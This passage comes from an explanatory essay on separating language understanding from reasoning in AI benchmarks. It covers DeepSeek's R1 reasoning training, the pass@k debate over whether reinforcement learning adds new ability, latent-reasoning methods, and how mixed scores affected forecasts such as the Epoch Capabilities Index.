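ADeLe depends on GPT-4o's ratings, though not on which other models are in the sample. Five people rated a sample of the questions and discussed their differences to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with that consensus, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. But some of its ratings were odd. For example, the panel gave a question about the results of fertilisation 0 for applied science, presumably because it is basic biology, while GPT-4o gave it 4.

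GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its ratings might reflect what it finds hard itself, so Zhou and colleagues repeated them with DeepSeek's V3. The predictions were about as good, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, so this bias can't be the main explanation. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave somewhat worse ratings.

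The two substitute raters agreed with people less about verbal comprehension than about logical reasoning. For DeepSeek's V3, agreement was 0.76 on comprehension and 0.89 on reasoning, and for the smaller model it was 0.71 and 0.91. These figures are still acceptable, but the comprehension ratings are among the less reliable ones, at least with those raters.

Even ratings that matched people's perfectly would still have a problem, because a model may misread things that people find easy. Any Korean adult would understand the candle problem that Qwen3-1.7B misread, so a rater following the guide should give the problem a low comprehension level. The model's wrong answer would then probably count against its quantitative reasoning, although its arithmetic was correct. The ratings would also miss most of what Jiang and Zhai found, because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, two similar wordings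 of a question would typically get the same levels even if a model answers them differently.

Any such faults can spread as others adopt the ratings. *Scales++* (2025), which chooses small sets of test questions to stand in for large ones, uses 16 of the dimensions and again has GPT-4o assign the levels.

### The case for a single number

Even if language and reasoning are different things, it may not be worth measuring them separately. If models that are good at one are nearly always good at the other, a single score will predict most results and be easier to estimate than 18 separate ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges many benchmarks into one scale.

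There is good evidence for this view. Ruan and colleagues found that a few components, drawn only from results on simpler tests, were enough to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. They also used small models to predict several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. Zhou and colleagues' predictions support this view in one respect. Predictions based on GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, score 0.70 on new benchmarks, not far below the 0.75 for predictions based on all 19 ratings.

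The difference nearly disappears for the six reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the full ratings average 0.70 and the single difficulty rating averages 0.69, compared with 0.77 and 0.68 for the nine other models. Zhou and colleagues think the full ratings do worse for the strongest models because the benchmarks contain too few very hard questions. That is plausible, but until someone repeats the test with harder questions, their results give little reason to think that separate ratings predict a reasoning model's success on a new benchmark much better than overall difficulty does.

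However, a single number predicts well only while the abilities rise and fall together. In the invented table, one factor describes models A to E perfectly, and someone who knew only those five would expect a model with a grammar score of 90 to score 60 in logic, but model F scores 20. Developers can cause such departures in real models. Among the models Burnell and colleagues studied, those trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) and lower core language modelling scores (−0.50) than the others. These correlations don't prove that the training caused either difference, but averaging the two abilities would have hidden both.

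Predicting performance is also different from explaining it. A company choosing between two models for ordinary office work may need only the general score, but finding out whether last year's gains came from better reasoning requires separate measures, however well the general score predicts performance.

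## Training language models to reason

Reasoning training works as a natural experiment because a developer can reward a language model for right answers and then test which abilities have changed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek did this, scores in competition mathematics rose by 15 points, while scores for following instructions and for working out what a pronoun refers to hardly changed. Researchers still disagree about whether such training gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it more reliable at using what it learned from predicting text.

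### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek describes two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which came out in January 2025 and later appeared in the journal *Nature*. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and R1 went through several more stages of training. Both began as a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. For R1-Zero, each training step went like this:

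1. The training program picks 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic.
2. The model writes 16 responses to each question. Each response has a reasoning trace followed by an answer.
3. A program checks the answers, for example by running code on test cases. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. There is a second reward for keeping to the required layout.
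4. The training program compares each response with the others to the same question. It then adjusts the model to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Leaving the layout reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has to get a question right occasionally before it can learn from it.

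At this stage nobody showed the model how to reason. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as at the start. But it had already seen reasoning in earlier training. DeepSeek says the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

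### Choosing a fair starting point

The first figure is hard to interpret, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% may not be a direct measure of improved reasoning. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that researchers shouldn't use base models to judge reasoning at all. A base model continues a text in a likely way, whether or not the continuation is correct. Textbooks sometimes give a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model may respond to a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. This isn't a failed attempt to answer correctly, because base models aren't trained to do that.

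A correct answer can also mislead, because a procedure that involves no logic can produce it. Researchers have found a mechanism in a language model that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by collecting the names, dropping the repeated one and writing the one that is left. Applied to "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the same procedure drops A and B and gives C, which is the valid conclusion.

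Chan and colleagues accept tests of models trained to answer questions, and their definition of such models covers R1-Zero. A fair experiment therefore needs a "before" model that already tries to answer questions, and one of R1's intermediate versions does.

### Which abilities moved

DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, which produced a version called Dev1. Reinforcement learning aimed mainly at reasoning turned Dev1 into Dev2. The model then learned from about 800,000 further examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and went through a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These are some of the scores:

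| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| CLUEWSC (what a Chinese pronoun refers to) | 93.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| ArenaHard (open requests, judged by an AI) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
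| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open requests, judged by an AI) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |

From Dev1 to Dev2, mathematics and programming scores improved clearly, the instruction and pronoun scores changed by less than half a point, and the two judged tests moved in opposite directions. After Dev2, AIME rose by only 6 more points, while ArenaHard rose by 19 and AlpacaEval by 32. R1-Zero's scores are the most uneven of the four. It did nearly as well as R1 on AIME but followed fewer than half of the format instructions, so it is a real counterpart to the invented model G, which reasoned well without being fluent.

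This is good evidence that developers can move these groups of scores separately, but none of the tests measures language alone. The pronoun test also requires common sense, and its scores were already too high to rise much. The judged tests score what a model says together with how it says it. The gains from Dev1 to Dev2 included a 10-point rise in recall of little-known facts, so they weren't confined to reasoning either.

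The table also can't show whether Dev2 understood the questions better than Dev1 did. It may have, since learning to reason can improve understanding. DeepSeek found that adding reasoning traces to its non-reasoning examples made the model interpret users' requests more precisely.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported a blind comparison of GPT-4o with o1-preview, the company's first public reasoning model. Raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that raters preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. The two models may have differed in more than reasoning training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's.

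### Everyday words and textbook logic

Reasoning training may also affect how a model interprets ordinary words. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 200 short arguments of ten types and asked whether each conclusion followed. Everyday judgement and textbook logic agree on only some of these types. People told that they may have cake or fruit normally conclude that they may have cake, but this doesn't follow in standard logic. Standard logic does allow the step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", which sounds absurd.

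The reasoning models were nearly perfect on arguments where formal logic and everyday judgement agree. Where the two differ, the models did much worse when scored by everyday judgement. They almost always accepted arguments like this one: 2 + 2 doesn't equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside.

Developers had also trained instruction-following versions of two of the reasoning models, each from the same base model as its reasoning counterpart but without the reasoning training. When asked to write out their steps, these versions often came closer to everyday judgement than the reasoning models did. This suggests that the reasoning training caused the difference, although every model scored below 50% on three of the types.

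A model that accepts the argument about the blue car is applying classical logic correctly. Its mistake, if it is one, is choosing classical logic for an everyday "if", which is an error in what Stenning and van Lambalgen call reasoning to an interpretation. Ozeki and colleagues also told the models to use plausibility and common sense. This helped, but OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still followed textbook logic about as often as everyday judgement.

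Training on problems with formally checkable answers could plausibly teach a model to read "if" and "or" as a logician does. Its scores on logic benchmarks would then rise while its understanding of ordinary speech got worse. However, experts in logic selected the arguments, so the everyday labels are worth checking with other speakers.

### Reasoning traces that switch language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace. Its rewards depended only on the answer and the format, so mixing languages did not lower them. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

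For R1, DeepSeek added a third reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 1,000 words with 900 in the target language earns a reward of 0.9. To test the effect of this reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, once with the reward and once without. Without it, the model kept less and less to one language as training went on. With it, the model stayed consistent, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. Reasoning training can therefore erode a language skill, in this case the ability to keep to one language.

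Telling a model which language to use doesn't always work either. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) instructed five reasoning models to reason and answer in the language of the question. They used PolyMath, the benchmark from Kang and colleagues' study, in eight languages and at four levels of difficulty. One Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, even on the easiest problems. Phi-4-mini-reasoning used English throughout. More often, consistency fell as the problems got harder, either gradually or all at once. For Telugu questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output wrote 99.2% of its reasoning traces in Telugu at the easiest level and 11.7% at the next.

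Accuracy sometimes rose as consistency fell. In Swahili, the same model got 4.5% of the easiest problems right and 35.7% at the next level, while the share of its traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it did better because it switched to a language it reasons in more easily. That is probably part of the explanation, but Kang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, which reasoned mainly in English throughout, also did better in Swahili on the harder set. Some of the rise could therefore be because the harder problems had less Swahili to understand.

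### New ability or better use of an old one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute over what training adds by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, then

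P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. Its average success rate is 5.5% with one try per problem and 96% with 256 tries. Training then raises the first chance to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average rises to 45% with one try but falls to 50% with 256. An ordinary benchmark, which gives the model one try per problem, would show a large improvement even though the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

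Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one try, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. With 128 tries on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it had solved least often. It had written at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They concluded that the training made models find known solutions more often without adding new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's traces widened the range of problems it could solve.

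The sound derivations also limit what follows from Chan and colleagues' argument. A base model's low score with one try is weak evidence about its reasoning, but a correct multi-step solution shows that it can produce the reasoning, whatever it was trained to do. Yue and colleagues also note that base models often responded with badly formatted or nonsensical text. Part of the improvement with one try may therefore come from learning to give an answer in the expected form rather than from learning to reason.

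In one of several replies, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. A problem that a model solves once in eight tries is almost certain to count as solved in 256, so more training on it can't raise the score, but that training can narrow the model's range of approaches and lower the score on other problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of those gains could be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the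 base model's.

Other researchers report gains at every number of tries they tested, but they stopped at far smaller numbers than Yue and colleagues did. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents that did better with two tries after training than with sixteen before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model still partway through its text-prediction training raised scores with both 1 and 32 tries. Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds of tries to catch up with the trained ones, so these results don't rule out the untrained models catching up if given more tries.

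The clearest case of a model learning something new comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 tries and reused the shortcuts it had found. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

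The problems used strings of letters, so better reading of English can't explain the gain. However, the model had already learned each rule separately, and with more space the starting model might have solved some of the problems by a slower method. The training taught it a better method that combined steps it already knew.

Space limits matter in ordinary benchmarks too. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reasoning models that had undergone reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer scores zero, so

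score = share of responses finished × share of finished responses that are right

With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On one group of physics and mathematics problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning under a tight limit therefore comes from writing shorter answers.

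When the starting models had enough room, most of the gain came from the trained models being right more often on problems the starting models could already solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. But all the starting models could reason at length before the training began, so Yang's results are weaker evidence about a first round of training like R1-Zero's.

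Pass@k is an incomplete measure of ability. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that it doesn't detect changes among correct answers. A model could lose nine of its ten ways of solving a problem and keep the same score if it still succeeded as often.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can do. If the model already produces whole solutions occasionally, training mostly makes them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If it has mastered the separate steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so, as with the strings of letters. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail when a model never produced a complete solution, even if it had mastered every step. A modest number of worked examples of combining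 the steps made reinforcement learning effective.

This is the most convincing account of the dispute because it explains both sets of results, although Qu has tested it only on artificial tasks. It also suggests that language matters, since understanding the question is one of the steps. Rewarding right answers should therefore do little for a model that can hardly read Swahili.

### Reasoning in internal states

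Some researchers are building models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps without writing them down. Normally, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each position, uses it to choose a word fragment, and reads that fragment back in. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, which skips choosing a fragment and feeds the list back into the model as its next input. According to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with these lists, while another method, CODI, teaches the model to compress written reasoning into them.

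Reasoning in internal states is attractive because each state, a list of thousands of numbers, can hold far more information than a fragment of text. Choosing one fragment out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats writing as a compression that loses part of the reasoning, but notes that internal states may also carry noise and misleading associations. Existing methods typically use only about ten such states, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). Adding more doesn't always help, because running through all the planned steps can lose a better result that the model had reached earlier, as *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) shows.

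If methods such as Coconut and CODI worked well, a model's reasoning would depend less on how well it writes. It couldn't miscopy a number into its trace or drift from Telugu into English. But it would still have to read the question, and its reasoning wouldn't be independent of language, because both methods train models on written steps.

If models reasoned internally, testers could no longer read the steps. Kang and colleagues could see in Qwen3-1.7B's trace that it had replaced a candle with a matchstick. Internal reasoning can lose part of the question without any visible sign, and *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) notes that the loss may surface only as a later reasoning error.

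Researchers have begun to look for substitutes. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares internal states with the model's representations of written steps. For models that reason in visual internal states, *CALR* (2026) requires that the answer depend on those states and that a fixed decoder recover a sound derivation from them alone. A model that fails the second requirement may have reasoned badly, or may have reasoned well in a form the decoder can't put into words, so this test also has trouble separating reasoning from its expression.

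Tests that change only the question would still work. Jiang and Zhai's rewording test requires only the model's answers, and a tester could put Kang and colleagues' English translations in the question instead of the reasoning trace.

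## What mixed scores do to forecasts of reasoning

Forecasters often predict what AI will be able to do by extending a trend in benchmark scores. If the scores mix language and reasoning, a forecaster can mistake gains in language for gains in reasoning, or miss a change in what drives progress. Most recent forecasts of AI's mathematical ability were far too low. Mistaking language gains for reasoning gains probably explains little of this. Missing a change in what drives progress explains more, and measuring language and reasoning separately would have only partly prevented that error.

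### Two invented forecasts

Both examples use the both-needed formula, in which the score is the share of questions a model understands times the share of those that it solves. In the first, three successive models get better at understanding but not at solving:

| Model | Understands | Solves, once understood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
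| Third | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The score rises by 0.12 from each model to the next, so a straight line predicts 0.66 for the fourth. But a model that solves 60% of what it understands can't score above 0.60, even if it understands everything. Someone who saw only the scores would think that reasoning had nearly doubled, when it had stayed at 60%.

A more sophisticated curve doesn't help, because the three scores contain no evidence of the ceiling. Forecasters often fit S-shaped curves because scores can't go above 1. An S-shaped curve fitted to these three scores also predicts 0.66 for the fourth model, and then keeps rising towards 1.

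In the second example, understanding stays at 0.95. Several models in a row solve 60% of what they understand, so they all score 0.57. Then a new kind of training raises that share to 90%, and the score jumps to about 0.86. A forecaster would have had no reason to expect this from the earlier scores, and might reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

Separate measures would prevent the first error, because the score for solving would stay at 0.6. In the second example, the score for solving would also stay at 0.6 until the jump. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to know that developers were trying a new training method and have some evidence that it worked. Separate measures would still show afterwards that the jump came from solving.

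### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters who want to avoid depending on one benchmark can use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into this single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, its index score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope measures how quickly scores change around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a machine learning test with a slope of 0.08.

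A program estimates all these values together from the table of results, so models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, which makes it more useful for tracking long-term trends than a benchmark on which models eventually reach the top score.

Because each model has only one capability value, the index can't show which ability improved. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the rise from 0.30 to 0.54 in the first invented example would be worth ten index points, although solving never changed. (One benchmark has limited influence on the real index, so the same thing would have to happen on many of them.)

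The index rose much faster after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, which gained 6 points a year, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which have gained 14 a year since September 2024. These are some of the scores behind the two lines:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
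| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

GPT-6 Astra later reached 169, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

A forecaster who extended the slower line to November 2026 would have predicted a best score of about 146, which is 28 points too low and less than GPT-5 scored in August 2025. This resembles the second invented example, except that here the index had been rising slowly beforehand instead of staying flat.

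Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the extra speed comes from better reasoning. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. However, several curves that simply bend upwards did nearly as well.

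The report also warns that several things changed within a few months. Developers did more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. If that date is right, reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, but the data are noisy, so the acceleration is hard to date to within a few months.

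Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

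### How the forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

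Some of the largest misses were on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

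Scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems, in tier 4, rose just as quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name.

Forecasts about unsolved problems were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes) was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

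Other forecasts in the review did better. Todd's prediction about the length of tasks AI can complete seems on track, and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

### How much the mixture explains

Better language understanding can't explain much of the rise on FrontierMath. Under the both-needed formula, a score of 94% means the models understood at least 94% of the problems and solved at least 94% of those they understood. If better understanding had caused the whole rise from 40%, the models of late 2025 would have understood only about 43% of the problems. That is hard to believe, since GPT-5 got 99.6% on school word problems in English once Peter and colleagues had corrected the test's faults.

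FrontierMath problems are harder to read than school problems, so the models of late 2025 may not have understood all of them. If they understood only 90%, they solved 44% of the ones they understood, and the later models solved at least 94%. The score rose by a factor of 2.35, and better understanding could explain at most a factor of 1.11, or about an eighth of the rise on a logarithmic scale. The 90% is a guess, but even at 80%, better understanding would explain only about a quarter of the rise.

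Todd gives two main reasons for the miss, neither of which is about mixing language with reasoning. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, but on the kind of curve that scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

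Together these two mistakes could produce a miss of roughly this size. Take an invented benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, on which the best model scores 20% in August 2025. The index formula gives these scores for the end of 2026, sixteen months later:

| Assumed pace, in index points a year | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 6, the trend before reasoning models | 57% |
| 10, halfway | 80% |
| 14, the trend with reasoning models | 93% |

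So even a forecaster who expected the old pace to return should have predicted a large rise on a benchmark this steep. A forecaster who also extended the scores in a straight line would have predicted a much smaller rise. If a score has just risen from 10% to 20%, a straight line gives 50% after three more steps of the same size, while an S-shaped curve gives 74%.

Todd's doubt about the pace is an example of the second error. The driver of progress had changed, and forecasters couldn't tell whether the change would last. Separate measures might have helped if forecasters had combined them with information about training. The scores of DeepSeek's intermediate models, for instance, suggested that the gains came from a particular training method. A forecaster who also knew that developers had only begun to use this method on a large scale would have had less reason to expect a return to the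 old pace.

Faster investment is another possible cause. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This growth could explain the forecasters' errors only to the extent that it exceeded their expectations. Revenue gives some sign that it did. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

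Todd doesn't seem to have underestimated the industry's resources. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out too high, but the FrontierMath forecast was far too low. More likely, Todd underestimated how much mathematical ability those resources would produce.

Epoch AI points out that developers also concentrated on mathematics, and some of the best FrontierMath scores come from models working at maximum reasoning effort. Both would make scores rise faster than overall ability. No one has measured how much each cause contributed, but people also underestimated revenue, which involves no test questions.

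### Forecasting each skill separately

The most direct remedy is to forecast language and reasoning separately. Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Sloth*, short for "skills scaling laws". A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training text. Ordinary scaling laws predict a single quantity, such as a benchmark score. *Sloth* first predicts a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and instruction-following, and then uses them to predict scores on 12 benchmarks.

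The method, much like that of Ruan and colleagues, assumes that all model families gain skills from size and training text in a similar way, but that some do so more efficiently. Researchers can therefore estimate how well a large model will perform without training a series of smaller ones in the same family.

A method like this might detect that only one skill was improving in the first invented example. But *Sloth* adds the skills together before turning them into a score, so it is a compensatory model and wouldn't reproduce the ceiling of 0.60. It also infers the skills from patterns in the scores, as factor analysis does, so it can separate only abilities that vary separately among the models in the data.

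*Sloth* would be even harder to use on the best current systems, because leading companies rarely publish their models' size or the amount of training text. Reasoning training also adds ability without making a model larger, so a formula based only on size and text would not have predicted the gains it brought in 2024. A forecaster could add the amount of reasoning training to the formula, but only once there were enough models to estimate its effect.

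Epoch AI offers a simpler division, with separate versions of its index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. It explains that a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160. But these versions separate subjects rather than abilities, so a mathematics score still depends on reading the problem, and there is no version for language.

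### Forecasting tasks

Forecasts can also predict which tasks AI will be able to do and leave open which abilities those tasks require. The best-known measure for this is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR. It is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. For software tasks and a 50% success rate, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months.

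Time horizons have no ceiling, so they avoid the problem with percentages that misled Todd. Forecasters still underestimated them. Most of the panel expected a horizon of 3 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Todd had predicted 6 hours.

A time horizon mixes language and reasoning just as a benchmark score does, since an AI agent that misreads its instructions fails the task. This doesn't matter for predicting when AI will be able to do a week of programming, but it does if the trend is used to predict reasoning in general, or performance in a field with a different balance of abilities. The Government Office for Science similarly says that time horizons are a useful sign of progress in structured work with checkable results but don't directly measure messier kinds of thinking.

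Time horizons don't protect forecasts against a change in what drives progress either. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that their growth also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024, so a forecast that extended the previous trend would have been too low.

The UK scenarios handle this problem better than most forecasts because they distinguish domains where answers can be checked from those where they can't. The Government Office for Science describes five possible futures, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Even in Slow Burn, the first of the two where progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation and writes nearly all code, but it remains worse than skilled people at open-ended tasks, strategic thinking and negotiation.

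This division follows from how reasoning training works, since a program can reward right answers only if it can recognise them. It therefore gives some indication of where the next jump is likely to come, which a split between language and reasoning doesn't. It would have pointed to mathematics in 2025, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming.

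The boundary may not stay where the scenarios put it. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights. By October 2026, four months after the scenarios came out, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which surely required some novel insights. Mathematics is a checkable domain, so these results don't contradict the division, but they suggest that work can be both checkable and original. Developers may also find ways to check more kinds of work, for instance by having one model grade another's essays or plans.

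The scenarios, like the OECD's, show policymakers a range of possibilities. They are not forecasts, and the Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

### Keeping one index

The case for a single index is that its forecasts have been fairly good since the trend changed. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026, gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, so the comparison isn't exact. The forecast missed by 6 points on a scale that had risen by more than 20 in the previous year, a much smaller miss than most forecasters made on FrontierMath.

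A single index works well when abilities rise together, as the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data suggests they often do. It also averages out the oddities of individual benchmarks and can reveal changes in the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting sudden accelerations as one of its uses.

Epoch AI's method can detect an acceleration but not predict one. Its two lines fit the data well because analysts now know where to put the break. In August 2024 the same method would have produced a single line showing slow progress. If developers found another way to improve reasoning next year, or if reasoning training stopped producing gains, the index would show the change only afterwards.

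A high index score also doesn't guarantee good work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A forecaster can use more than one of these methods. The index is a sensible default for the general pace. Using it to forecast reasoning requires checking that the models along the trend understood the questions about equally well, which might take only a small set of reworded or simplified problems. Forecasting a change of pace requires knowing what developers are training their models to do, which none of the scores show.

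### The best models in English

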